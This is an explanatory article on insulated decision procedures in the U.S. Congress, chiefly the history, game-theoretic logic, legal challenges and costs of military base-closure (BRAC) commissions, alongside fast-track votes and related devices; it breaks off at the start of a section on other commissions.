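# Insulated decision procedures: base-closure commissions, fast-track votes and other all-or-nothing packages

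## How legislatures split packages, and the procedures that prevent it

An insulated decision procedure is a way of making law that limits amendment, delay or lobbying between the drafting of a proposal and its adoption. In most versions, a commission, a president, a committee or a group of party leaders drafts a package of measures, which the legislature must accept or reject as a whole in an up-or-down vote, with no amendments allowed. The best-known American examples are the commissions that picked military bases for closure and the "fast-track" rules under which Congress has voted on trade agreements. Congress created both because its ordinary procedure has so many points at which a bill can be stopped, or changed until its own supporters no longer want it. An emergency bill on artificial intelligence would have to go through the same procedure unless Congress created another one for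 it.

### The ordinary route through Congress

A bill becomes law in the United States when the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100) pass it in identical wording and the President signs it. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the process. A new bill goes first to a committee that specialises in its subject. The chair decides which bills get attention, and a bill that the chair ignores usually dies there without a vote. For the others, the committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments, including ones that replace the whole text. A majority of the committee then sends the bill to the full chamber.

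In the House, the leaders of the majority party are the main agenda setters, the people who choose which proposals come to a vote. Most bills take a quick path that allows forty minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. For each of the rest, the House Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of thirteen seats, writes a rule setting the terms of debate and amendment. An open rule lets members offer amendments with few restrictions, while a closed rule forbids floor amendments. So a House majority can already keep an individual bill whole if its leaders agree.

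Senate leaders have no such tool. Senators can usually propose amendments unrelated to the bill, and a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. A senator can therefore filibuster, which means prolonging debate, or threatening to, so that the final vote never comes. Supporters can end a filibuster through cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths (usually 60 senators) agree, further consideration is limited to thirty hours, and only germane amendments filed in advance are allowed. The bill itself needs only a simple majority to pass, but supporters may first need 60 votes twice, once to bring the bill up and again to end debate on it.

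That threshold is under pressure from both parties. President Trump pressed Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster, but their leader, John Thune, refused, according to Cole's *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and are weighing five approaches to reform, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), though Trump's veto could keep even the most sweeping from having practical effect until 2029.

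When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, they either trade amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee of members from both. The committee's compromise needs a majority of the House negotiators and a majority of the Senate negotiators, and after that neither chamber can amend it. Congress therefore routinely votes on whole packages, but ordinarily nothing guarantees that a package will get that far or that the Senate will reach a vote on it.

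Finally, the President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, but it rarely does. Members who voted for a bill may still be unwilling to override their own President's veto of it. In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of bills for two infrastructure projects, one for drinking water in Colorado and one in the Everglades, although both bills had passed Congress unanimously, as The Straits Times reported in *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*.

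### How a majority loses its own bill

Delay is the simpler of the two dangers. An invented legislature of 100 members illustrates the other. Thirty members represent rural districts, thirty represent cities, and forty oppose any new spending. A bill would pay for irrigation and buses. Rural members value the irrigation at +3 and the spending on buses at −1, while city members value the buses at +3 and the spending on irrigation at −1. Rural and city members each gain 2 points from the whole bill, so it passes 60 to 40.

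If the legislature votes on the two halves separately, the irrigation and the buses each lose 30 to 70. The 60 members could try a logroll, in which each side votes for the other's favoured item. But once the irrigation has passed, rural members gain a point by voting against the buses despite their promise, and city members who expect this will not vote for the irrigation. A single vote on the whole bill removes the opportunity to break the deal.

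An opponent who can offer amendments has a subtler way to defeat the bill. Suppose one of the forty opponents proposes letting the irrigation scheme draw water from a protected wetland. Rural members like the idea, but it makes the bill worth 4 points less to city members. The opponents, who want no bill at all, vote for the amendment alongside the rural members, and it passes 70 to 30. The bill is now worth −2 to city members, so they join the opponents on the final vote and it fails, 30 to 70. This is a wedge amendment because it splits the bill's supporters, and a killer amendment because the bill then fails.

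Rural members could have stopped the tactic by voting against extra water. They would have kept a bill worth 2 points to them and lost nothing. Whether they vote that way depends on whether they spot the trap and can explain the vote to farmers at home. The tactic is most dangerous on subjects where that vote is hard to explain.

The result in the example also depends on the reversion outcome, meaning what happens if the package fails. So far failure has meant no irrigation and no new buses, a score of zero. Suppose instead that the cities' existing bus service shuts down unless a bill passes, and that city members would lose 3 points as a result. They would now accept the wetland amendment, since −2 is better than −3. The bill would become law, and the opponents' trick would backfire. Someone who wants to hold a package together can therefore either forbid the amendment or make failure more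 painful.

### Four devices under one name

People use "up-or-down vote" loosely, for at least four different arrangements. In one of them the legislature need not vote at all.

Under silent approval, the package takes effect unless the legislature acts to stop it. For base closures, once the President had approved a commission's list and sent it to Congress, the list took effect unless Congress enacted a resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list. Any vote was on whether to reject the list, so a member who wanted the closures voted no.

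Under a guaranteed vote, the package takes effect only if the legislature approves it, and the rules ensure only that the vote takes place by a deadline. The Congressional Research Service, in *“Fast-Track” or Expedited Procedures* (2003), lists what this guarantee requires. A committee that misses its deadline loses the bill, which then has a right to reach the floor. Nobody may amend it, debate is short, and each chamber must promptly take up the identical bill from the other. Leaving out any of these rules can allow delay. In two trade bills from the 105th Congress (1997–98), some resolutions got fast treatment only after a committee chose to release them, so the committee could kill them by doing nothing. The research service thought the omission was very likely deliberate.

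A penalty default is an outcome that all sides dislike and that takes effect automatically if they fail to agree. It changes what happens without an agreement, and it need not restrict amendments. In 2011, for example, Congress set up a joint committee, soon known as the supercommittee, to agree on reducing the deficit, with automatic spending cuts to follow if it failed.

The fourth device ties the vote to the government's survival. Under Article 49.3 of the French constitution, the prime minister can declare a bill a matter of confidence, and the National Assembly can then stop it only by voting the government out of office. Congress has no equivalent, because an American president does not need its confidence to stay in office.

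| Device | Who drafts | If nobody acts | Who can block | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent approval | An independent commission | The package takes effect | The President, before sending it on; after that, only a new law | Base closures |
| Guaranteed vote | The President, after negotiating an agreement | The bill leaves committee automatically and comes to a vote; without a yes, existing law stands | A simple majority in either chamber | Trade agreements |
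| Penalty default | A joint committee of Congress | Automatic spending cuts begin | A deadlocked committee, either chamber or the President, at the price of the cuts | The 2011 supercommittee |
| Vote tied to the government's survival | The government | The bill passes the National Assembly | An absolute majority of the Assembly, which also brings the government down | France's Article 49.3 |

The devices can be combined. Had the supercommittee produced a proposal, the proposal would also have received a guaranteed vote without amendment. The devices also differ a good deal in how much majority support they require. Trade rules can bring an implementing bill to a vote without action by the leadership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)*, but the bill still needs more yes votes than no votes. Under silent approval, a package can take effect even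 if it would have lost such a vote.

All the American versions are weak as a way for one legislature to bind later ones (entrenchment). Congress writes them into statutes, but the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, so either chamber can later waive or rewrite the procedure.

### *INS v. Chadha* and the price of saying no

For half a century, many statutes let a single chamber of Congress vote down an executive decision that would otherwise take effect without a vote. This power was called the legislative veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court cited a count of 295 such provisions in 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975.

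Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation on grounds of extreme hardship. The law let either chamber of Congress cancel such a suspension by resolution, and in December 1975, days before the deadline, the House did so for Chadha and five other people. The House passed the resolution without debate or a recorded vote, and members had no printed copy of it. The resolution did not go to the Senate or the President.

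The Court ruled for Chadha, seven to two. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the House had changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, which is legislation whatever the House called it. Under the Constitution, legislation must pass both chambers and be presented to the President. The Court was willing to grant that the legislative veto was useful, but held that this did not make it constitutional. According to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*, Justice White argued in dissent that this reasoning was too formal for modern government, because executive agencies were making more and more of the country's policy and Congress had kept the veto to restore some balance.

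Since then, Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by a measure that both chambers pass and the President signs, or that survives a veto. This made base-closure lists much harder to block. Opponents would be asking the President to reject recommendations he had just approved, so a veto was likely, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015). In practice, they needed two-thirds of both chambers. The ruling has little effect on guaranteed-vote procedures, because these end in an ordinary law anyway.

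A 1976 statute allowed Congress to end a national emergency declared by the President if both chambers passed a resolution, with no need for the President's signature. After *Chadha*, Congress amended the statute in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which goes to the President. This raised the vote needed to end an emergency over the President's objection from a majority in each chamber to two-thirds. The amendment's sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, nevertheless argued that little would change in practice, since a President at odds with Congress would produce an impasse under either form. By February 2025, members had introduced sixteen resolutions to end an emergency and one had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025).

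In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. *House votes to slap back Trump's tariffs on Canada* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) called the result largely symbolic. Under the original statute, a majority vote in the Senate as well would have ended the emergency. Overriding a veto with the same turnout would have required 287 votes in the House, 68 more than the measure received.

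*Chadha* still allows Congress to write a statute under which an executive action ends unless Congress approves it. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes one such proposal, the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would have ended every declared emergency after 30 days without congressional approval. A draft from Rep. Roy's office (2026) would require an enacted resolution of approval for each renewal. Under this design, a President who wants to continue an emergency needs a majority in both chambers, and opponents in either chamber can end it by declining to vote.

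## The base-closure commission and the dilemma it solved

The United States closed no major military bases between 1977 and 1988, although nearly everyone involved agreed that it had too many. The Army built Fort Douglas, in Salt Lake City, in 1862 to protect telegraph and stagecoach routes. By the 1980s the fort had shrunk to one percent of its original size, and much of what remained stood in the middle of a university campus. Yet Utah's members of Congress had defeated the Carter administration's attempt to close it, as the political scientist Kenneth Mayer recounts in *The Limits of Delegation* (Cato Institute, 1999).

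### How the closures stopped

Until the mid-1970s Congress mostly left base closures to the executive branch. In the 1960s the Pentagon announced 954 realignment actions (closing bases, or moving and shrinking the units on them) and carried out all but two, according to Twight's *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism* (1989). Members who lost a base could do little more than protest at a hearing.

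The Pentagon announced large cuts as the Vietnam War ended, and in 1976 Congress passed a bill requiring a one-year wait before any major closure. President Ford vetoed it but signed a later version with a 60-day wait. The shorter wait changed little, because the Pentagon also had to complete an environmental review that would take at least a year. In 1977 Congress made the restrictions permanent.

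Under the 1977 law, the Pentagon had to announce that a base was a candidate for closure, study the environmental effects, and then send Congress a detailed justification. The announcement warned the base's defenders early, and they could then sue over the study. *Running for Cover* (Brito 2010) quotes Representative Dick Armey of Texas describing the tactic. A study could take two years and cost over $1 million. Opponents could then ask a court to order a new one because the first had overlooked something, and could challenge the second in the same way. After several years, the whole town would be up in arms and the pressure to cancel the closure would be almost irresistible. Local lawsuits delayed the closure of Rickenbacker Air Force Base in Ohio for six years. The tactic also made members of Congress look public-spirited, since they were defending the environment and not just local payrolls.

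Members had other ways to block closures, including the budget. In 1976 the Pentagon proposed to cut Loring Air Force Base in Maine by 83 percent. The Maine delegation fought the cut for years, then persuaded Congress to pay for new buildings at Loring. Congress spent so much on them that, by 1985, a Pentagon official testified that closing the base no longer made sense. By then the Pentagon had not proposed a new list of closures for six years.

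Congress loosened the law slightly in 1985, and each military service put forward one base to see whether anything had changed. The Army soon withdrew its candidate, a laboratory in Watertown, Massachusetts. The Army blamed faulty data, but a defense official told Twight that the real reason was pressure from the state's legislators. Congress banned spending even on a study of closing the Air Force's candidate, Mather Air Force Base in California.

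Besides wanting to protect local jobs, many members feared that a president with a free hand would close bases to punish his opponents. President Johnson had a reputation for closing Air Force bases in districts that had voted against him. President Nixon reportedly did the same to Massachusetts in 1973, after it became the only state to vote against him. Both stories are weak evidence. The 1973 package contained 274 actions across the country, so Massachusetts might have lost bases anyway. An episode from 1986 is stronger evidence. When Congress asked the Pentagon for budget cuts, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger offered to close three bases, each in the district of a different leading Democrat, including the Speaker of the House.

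Members of Congress would save every base if they could, and they would not hand the choice to an executive they distrusted, so a workable procedure had to restrain both Congress and the executive.

### Ten districts and ten bases

A hypothetical legislature shows why members might agree to give up their power over base closures. It has ten districts, each with one member and one base. Each base costs 10 a year, split equally, so every district pays 1 a year for each open base. A base brings its own district 7 a year in jobs and trade, so keeping it open is a net loss of 3 a year for the ten districts together.

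Suppose first that each member can block the closure of the local base, roughly as under the 1977 law. Blocking keeps 7 for the district and costs it only 1, so every member blocks, whatever the others do. All ten bases stay open, and each district receives 7, pays 10, and ends up at −3. Closing all ten would have left each district at 0.

Mayer calls this a collective dilemma, in which each member acts sensibly but together they produce a result none prefers. He notes that it is hard to escape because closing one base saves each taxpayer very little compared with what the surrounding town loses.

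If a majority decides and no single member can block a closure, six members can agree on a logroll that keeps their own bases and closes the other four. Every district then pays 6. The six districts that keep their bases each receive 7, for a net gain of 1, while the other four each lose 6. The six members prefer this to closing every base, even though the ten districts together lose 18.

But before the deal forms, nobody knows who will be in it. A member with the same chance of joining as everyone else has a 6/10 probability of gaining 1 and a 4/10 probability of losing 6. The expected result is 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8, which is worse than the certain 0 from a package that closes all ten. Every member would therefore vote for the package if the vote came before the deal formed. A member would prefer to gamble on the deal only if he or she were more than 6/7 (about 86 percent) sure of being among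 the six.

So Congress had to commit before anyone saw a list of bases to close. Mayer borrows the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance" for this, and Twight draws the same idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Senator Phil Gramm of Texas told a Senate hearing, "You have to get people to vote on the principle and not the practice." He had tried in 1985 to create a closure fund not tied to named bases, but Congress took it out of the bill.

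In practice, members were less uncertain about which bases would close than those in the example. They could guess which bases were most obviously surplus, and Brito notes that some who expected to lose one fought the commission bill. But a real commission would not close every base, so members who felt safe also had a good reason to vote for the bill, since their districts would share the savings and keep their bases. The bill could pass as long as the members who expected to lose a base were a minority.

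Congress also had to agree on what it wanted. By the late 1980s the deficit was large and the defense budget was shrinking, and most members accepted that some bases had to close, though they preferred closures outside their own districts. The commission only had to choose which ones. In Mayer's view, Congress gives an outside body this much power only when the question is narrow. Letting a commission compare two air bases gives it much less authority than letting it decide between mass transit and college aid.

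### Armey's two bills

Armey was a former economics professor in his second term, with no military base in his district and no seat on the committees that oversaw them. In 1987 he proposed a commission that would list bases for closure. The Defense Secretary could then close any base on the list, regardless of environmental law. The amendment was 15 votes ahead when the time for voting ran out, but Democratic leaders held the vote open and got enough members to switch to defeat it, 197 to 192, according to a *New York Times* editorial that Brito quotes. The proposal's weakness was that the Secretary could choose which of the listed bases to close, and so could still spare friends and punish enemies.

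The 1988 bill took that choice away by requiring the Secretary to accept every recommendation or none. Congress could also reject the whole list. It knew who most of the commissioners would be, because Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had consulted lawmakers and appointed nine commissioners in May, months before the final vote. He recruited two former members of Congress, one from each party, as co-chairs.

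House committees nearly undid the bill. Their proposals included studies of the social and economic effects, hearings at the affected bases, and a requirement that Congress actively approve the list. Armey got most of these proposals removed, and President Reagan signed the law in October 1988.

The reform had passed by 370 to 31 in the House and 82 to 7 in the Senate. Twight was suspicious of margins that large and suggested that so many members may have voted for it because it had so many loopholes. Congress would still have to provide money for the closures each year, so members could refuse to fund the closure of a particular base. Environmental law no longer applied to the choice of bases, but it still applied to the work of closing them. Her worry was fair in 1989, but the loopholes mattered less than she feared. After the first round, according to Mayer, Congress provided the money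 in advance.

### From the Pentagon's list to a binding closure

The 1988 law covered a single round of base realignment and closure (BRAC). The Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990 created the procedure for rounds in 1991, 1993 and 1995, and Congress later amended it to allow a 2005 round.

Congress first set the criteria, giving four measures of military value, such as a base's ability to handle a surge in forces, priority over savings, the local economy, the capacity of nearby communities and the environment. Congress had let the Pentagon write the criteria for the three earlier rounds under the 1990 act, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the two sets were almost identical.

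On May 13, 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld sent an independent commission 190 recommendations, including the closure of 33 major bases. The commission approved 119 unchanged, amended 45, substantially rewrote 13, rejected 13 and added five of its own. Of the 33 major closures, it approved 21, turned seven into realignments and rejected five. These figures come from the House Committee on Armed Services' *Disapproving the Recommendations of the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Commission* (2005).

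The revised list reached President George W. Bush on September 8. He could approve all of it or send it back to the commission with objections, but he could not remove a base himself. If he had sent nothing to Congress by the legal deadline, the round would have ended. He approved the list on September 15.

Congress then had 45 days, not counting recesses of more than three days, to reject the list by resolution. Davis (2005) explains the rules in *“Fast Track” Congressional Consideration of Recommendations of the Base Realignment and Closure Commission*. The act set the resolution's wording, so nobody could draft a version that spared one base. Under the usual fast-track limits, the Armed Services Committee in each chamber had 20 days to consider the resolution, and each chamber had two hours to debate it.

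These deadlines helped opponents of the list because a committee chair who favored the closures could not protect them by holding the resolution in committee, and a senator could not filibuster it. The House could also relax the timetable. In 1989 it agreed unanimously to postpone its vote until April 18 and allow ten hours of debate.

In 2005 the committee voted 43 to 14 to recommend that the House reject the resolution, and the House did so. The Pentagon then had two years to begin the closures and six to finish them.

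In the 1988 round, the Defense Secretary appointed all 12 commissioners and made the all-or-nothing choice. The 1990 act gave both powers to the President, with appointments subject to Senate confirmation. The first commission had been at work since May, but its final deadline came less than ten weeks after Reagan signed the law. Later rounds took much longer, which gave towns and states time to organize lobbying campaigns.

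### What silent approval added

Brito thinks the base-closure lists took effect because Congress did not have to vote for them, whereas many accounts credit the up-or-down vote. He was writing in 2010, when members of Congress were proposing budget commissions modeled on BRAC. Their bills copied the ban on amendments, but a commission's plan would take effect only if Congress voted for it.

Because the President can veto a resolution rejecting a list, opponents of a list the President supports need two-thirds of each chamber to block it, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The list therefore survives if 146 House members or 34 senators support it. Under a guaranteed vote, it would need 218 House members and 51 senators, or 50 with the Vice President's tie-breaking vote.

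In the ten-district legislature, suppose a commission closes six bases and leaves four. Each of the four districts that keep a base receives 7 and pays 4, for a gain of 3. Each of the other six receives nothing and still pays 4, so it ends up at −4, compared with −3 if all ten bases stayed open. Six members therefore prefer no closures, and if the list needs the legislature's approval, it fails 4 to 6. But if the list takes effect automatically and the President would veto a rejection, opponents need seven votes to override him and have only six. The closures then go ahead, leaving the ten districts together better off by 18.

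No list came close to needing this protection. In the votes below, opponents never won much more than a fifth of a chamber, so the lists would have survived even if a simple majority could have rejected them. If silent approval mattered, it was because it changed what members had to vote on. They could support closures in principle and later decline to rescue a particular group of bases without ever voting to close one, which spared them some blame at home.

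The lopsided votes do not show whether Congress would have approved the same lists if it had been required to vote for them. A member who would not help save someone else's shipyard might still have refused to vote for a list that included it, or demanded something in return. Brito's explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested by comparing rounds because all five used silent approval. The ban on amendments was surely necessary as well. If members could have removed bases one at a time, they could have gone back to trading votes to protect each other's bases.

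### *Dalton v. Specter*

Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania voted for the 1990 act. The 1991 closure list included the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. Specter introduced a resolution to reject the list, but the Senate never voted on it. He also sued, and in March 1994 he argued the case before the Supreme Court himself.

Specter claimed that officials had broken the act's procedural rules in choosing the shipyard, but he lost. In *Dalton v. Specter* the Court held that the commission's report was not binding until the President acted on it, so opponents could not challenge it as a final decision under the ordinary law on federal agencies. Courts also could not review how the President used the discretion that the act gave him. If Specter had won, every community on a list would have had a reason to sue, and judges might have taken out individual bases even though Congress and the President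 could not.

Something like this almost happened in 2005, when a federal court in Connecticut blocked a recommendation affecting one of the state's Air National Guard units, and the commission's chairman told Bush to treat that part of the list as withdrawn. An appeals court suspended the order the next day, according to the House Committee on Armed Services, and Bush sent Congress the complete list.

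### Results of the five rounds

Members of Congress introduced resolutions of disapproval in every round, and one chamber voted on a resolution each time. Davis lists the votes through 1995. Brito cites a dissertation by Brian Kehl for the changes to the Pentagon's lists in 1991, 1993 and 1995.

| Round | What the commission did | Vote on rejecting the list | Share for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
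| 1988 | Closed 86 installations fully and five partly, and changed 54 others | House, 43 to 381 | 10% |
| 1991 | Dropped four of the Pentagon's 31 major closures | House, 60 to 364 | 14% |
| 1993 | Dropped nine bases from the Pentagon's list | Senate, 12 to 83 | 13% |
| 1995 | Dropped five bases and added three | House, 75 to 343 | 18% |
| 2005 | Approved 21 of the Pentagon's 33 major closures | House, 85 to 324 | 21% |

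The first list included Mather and the Watertown laboratory, the two bases that members had protected only a year or so earlier. Fort Douglas was also on it. Loring, with its new buildings, stayed off the list until 1991.

The first four rounds closed almost 100 major bases, and the Pentagon expected them to save $6 billion a year after 2001, according to Mayer. The Pentagon later put the savings from all five rounds at $12 billion a year. It is fairly clear that the closures saved money, but the amounts are much less certain. Environmental cleanup cost more than expected, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has repeatedly questioned the Pentagon's figures.

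Part of the problem was how savings were calculated. In 1988 Carlucci said that a relocation costing $240 million and saving $40 million a year would pay for itself in six years. But he said that savings normally did not begin until about the fifth year. Twight allowed for the delay, discounted future savings at 10 percent a year, and found that the move would take about 48 years to pay for itself. The first commission did discount its figures, and estimated that its list would save $5.6 billion over 20 years.

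The 2005 commission estimated savings of $4.2 billion a year. Much of that was the pay of people whose jobs at the closed bases would disappear, but the Pentagon did not plan to shrink its forces and would go on paying them to work elsewhere. Excluding that pay, the estimate fell to about $2.5 billion a year. The cost of carrying out the round later rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion.

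## Why Congress stopped authorizing base-closure rounds

Congress last authorized a base-closure round in 2001. The round took place in 2005, and the commission's legal authority expired in April 2006. The Pentagon asked for another round in every budget from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2018. Congress refused each time, and the Pentagon then stopped asking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). By then a dispute over two bases in 1995 had damaged trust in the procedure, the 2005 round had cost far more than promised, and the easiest bases to close had already been closed. These causes did not all matter at the same time.

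### McClellan and Kelly

In June 1995 the commission voted to close two aircraft maintenance centers, at McClellan Air Force Base in Sacramento and Kelly Air Force Base in San Antonio. Neither was on the list the Pentagon submitted. McClellan would lose about 11,000 civilian jobs and Kelly 12,000, in two states that both parties considered important for the 1996 presidential election. The work was to move to three other centers, in Utah, Oklahoma and Georgia.

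President Clinton could save the two bases only by rejecting the whole list, and congressional leaders warned him not to. In July the Pentagon offered him an alternative called privatization in place. The bases would officially close, but private contractors would take over the buildings and most of the jobs. The Air Force had already done this at a smaller center in Ohio that the 1993 commission voted to close. Clinton approved the list and told Congress not to interfere with the plan.

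The all-or-nothing rule had worked as designed, but it did not limit what the executive did with a base afterwards. Floyd Spence, who chaired the House committee on the armed forces, accused the White House of putting presidential politics first. Members who agreed with him had no good way to respond, because rejecting the list would have kept every base on it open, including McClellan and Kelly.

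In 1997 House members with maintenance centers to protect added a provision to the defense budget that barred contractors from doing maintenance work at Kelly or McClellan while the three remaining centers were running below 80 percent of capacity, as they were. Clinton threatened a veto, and negotiators settled on a competition between contractors and the government centers. In April 1998 someone leaked a memo in which the acting Air Force secretary, Whitten Peters, described unusual White House interest in getting the defense company Lockheed Martin to bid and to do the work in California. Lockheed lost to a team of the Utah center and Boeing, but Representative Norm Sisisky told Peters that the memo had "absolutely destroyed any chance" of new rounds.

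Congress voted down the Pentagon's requests for new rounds in 1997, 1998 and 1999. In his Cato Institute article, Mayer attributes this partly to bitterness over the 1995 round. Some of the bitterness was self-interested, since the plan's opponents included members whose districts stood to gain the work. It also faded, and Congress authorized the 2005 round within a year of Clinton leaving office.

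### A closure round that built more than it saved

In 2001 Defense Secretary Rumsfeld told Congress that another round would free up money for other defense programs. By 2005 the Pentagon had a larger aim it called transformation, which meant rearranging its forces for the next 20 years and getting the services to share facilities. The resulting list created joint bases and joint medical centers, specified where troops returning from overseas would live, and relocated more than 125,000 people. Much of this required new buildings, and construction for the 2005 round cost $24.5 billion, compared with less than $7 billion for the four earlier rounds combined.

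GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012), from the Government Accountability Office, compares the commission's estimates with the Pentagon's later figures.

| 2005 round | Commission's estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost | $21 billion | $35.1 billion |
| Construction (part of that cost) | $13.2 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Savings per year | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
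| Net value over 20 years | $35.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Recommendations expected to lose money over 20 years | 30 of 182 | 75 of 182 |

The one-time cost rose by 67 percent, or by 53 percent in inflation-adjusted 2005 dollars, according to GAO. Fourteen recommendations accounted for 72 percent of the overrun. The cost of moving the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyzes satellite images, rose from $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion, partly because the agency added buildings it considered essential.

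Some of the overspending was deliberate. The Congressional Research Service quotes Lucian Niemeyer, a later Pentagon official in charge of bases, as saying that the department had chosen to use the round to renew its facilities and that the closure law had limited Congress's ability to oversee the cost. As in 1995, the procedure left the executive branch considerable freedom in carrying out the list.

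Overruns of this size can turn the gain from closing a base into a loss. In the imaginary legislature of ten districts, closing one base leaves the districts 3 a year better off in total, before counting the cost of the closure itself. If that cost is equivalent to 2 a year, the net gain is 1. If it rises by 67 percent, to about 3.3, the districts would have done better to keep the base.

To reassure Congress, the Pentagon proposed legal wording that would rule out changes that did not pay for themselves within 20 years, and promised a round focused on efficiency that would save about $2 billion a year. Congress still refused. Members had reason to doubt the promise. GAO later concluded that the Pentagon's savings estimates for past rounds were probably no longer valid, and the Pentagon admitted that it did not have complete records of how it had calculated them.

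### Harder closures and easier budgets

The first four rounds also used up many of the least controversial closures. Defense Secretary William Cohen said in the late 1990s that "all of the easy choices had been made." The military services had often picked the bases of low military value that were cheapest to close, so GAO warned in 1998 that future rounds might cost more. The 2005 round did cost more, but this is weak support for GAO's warning because so much of the money went toward the Pentagon's broader goals.

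Mayer also thought that members had less to gain from closures once the deficits of the 1980s had turned into surpluses. This explanation has become less convincing since 1999. Congress authorized the 2005 round after four years of surpluses, then refused new rounds in the early 2010s, when the deficit was large again and the automatic cuts that followed the supercommittee's failure were reducing the defense budget.

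The 2005 round probably best explains why Congress has refused to authorize new rounds since then, and the dispute over McClellan and Kelly probably best explains its refusals in the late 1990s. The shortage of easy closures would have made members more cautious in both periods. This judgment rests on a handful of decisions, and other things were changing too. The first four rounds took place while the armed forces were shrinking, but by 2005 the country was at war, and a member could more plausibly argue that the military might need the space.

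### How much space was spare

The Pentagon's case for a new round depended on showing that it still had too many bases. Its *DoD Infrastructure Capacity Report 2017* (2017) put the surplus at 19 percent. Analysts applied the 1989 ratio of forces to facilities to the forces of 2012. For aircraft, they measured facilities by the area of apron, the pavement where planes park. If 100 planes had 500,000 square yards of apron in 1989, 60 planes would need 300,000 in 2012, and a quarter of the apron at a base with 400,000 would be surplus.

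GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2018) lists several problems with this method. Facility standards had changed since 1989, and new weapons had different requirements. Measuring an air base by its apron left out hangars and maintenance buildings. In 14 of 32 categories, the calculation showed a shortage and the analysts recorded a surplus of zero. The sample of bases was not representative, and the services did not apply the method consistently.

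These flaws could make the estimate too high or too low. Modern aircraft may need more room than older ones, which would make the true surplus smaller. But if bases were already half empty in 1989, the method treats that empty space as normal and misses part of the surplus.

Mac Thornberry, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had a different complaint about an interim version from 2016, which put the surplus at 22 percent. That version assumed the smaller force planned for 2019, and Thornberry said nobody thought a military that small was wise, Federal News Network reported. The final version used the 2012 force, and the estimate fell three points, to 19 percent. Thornberry was right that the assumption mattered, but it could not explain most of the surplus.

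The Pentagon kept its estimate crude partly on purpose. It used broad categories to avoid identifying individual bases, and argued that only a closure round could fairly determine the surplus at each one. Congress wanted better evidence of surplus space, but a more convincing study would have revealed which members stood to lose before they voted on whether to hold a round. Members' uncertainty about this had made the earlier rounds possible.

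In 2020 the Pentagon switched to a new method and dropped the overall percentage. It reported that the Army and Air Force had some surplus, while the Navy and Marine Corps mostly had too little space. It also explained why surplus space can be unusable. If an Army post has 14 battalion headquarters, each with 20 percent more room than it needs, the post could on paper take nearly three more battalions, but no single building has room for even one. In January 2025 the active-duty Army reported about two million square feet of surplus space and a shortage of about the same size. A closure commission can do little about space like this, because it is scattered across bases the Army still uses.

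### No sixth round in sight

Congress has regularly added language against a new round to its annual defense laws, though some of it is weaker than it looks. A section of the fiscal 2019 authorization act is titled "Prohibition," but it provides only that nothing in that act authorizes a new round. The appropriations law for the same year was stricter and barred the Pentagon from using any of the law's funds to propose, plan or carry out a round.

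The fiscal 2026 authorization act provides $460 million for the base-closure account, $50 million more than the administration requested, according to Tilghman's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). With no round under way, the account mainly pays to clean up and maintain bases closed long ago. In the draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the closure title has a single section, which funds the same account but neither authorizes a round nor repeats the 2019 prohibition. The House has passed its bill, but the two chambers will probably not vote on a compromise until after the midterm elections, according to ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Leaving out the prohibition would make little difference because the Pentagon would still need a new law to hold a round.

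The 2019 act does let the Pentagon close a base without a commission if the state's governor requests it with support from the surrounding local governments. Governors can ask until the end of fiscal 2029, but none had by 2019. This is what we would expect from the ten-district example, because a district that volunteers its base gives up 7 a year to save 1.

The administration now wants to expand, and has requested $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *With $1.5 Trillion Request, Army, Air Force, Navy’s Unfunded Lists Focus Solely*. In August the Pentagon asked Congress for broad power to sell military property and lease it back with only 14 days' notice to the defense committees, according to Bennet's *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome* (2026). At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced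 plans for what he called the first new domestic base in 40 years and invited states to compete for it, according to ABC Color's *EEUU anuncia planes para construir la primera base militar en suelo nacional* (2026). Proposals are due by December 1, and a Pentagon official will lead the selection, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to choose site for new US base by June 2027*.

### Three copies with legal force

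Congress has also tried the base-closure model on other subjects. Many of the resulting commissions could only give advice, but at least three had legal power.

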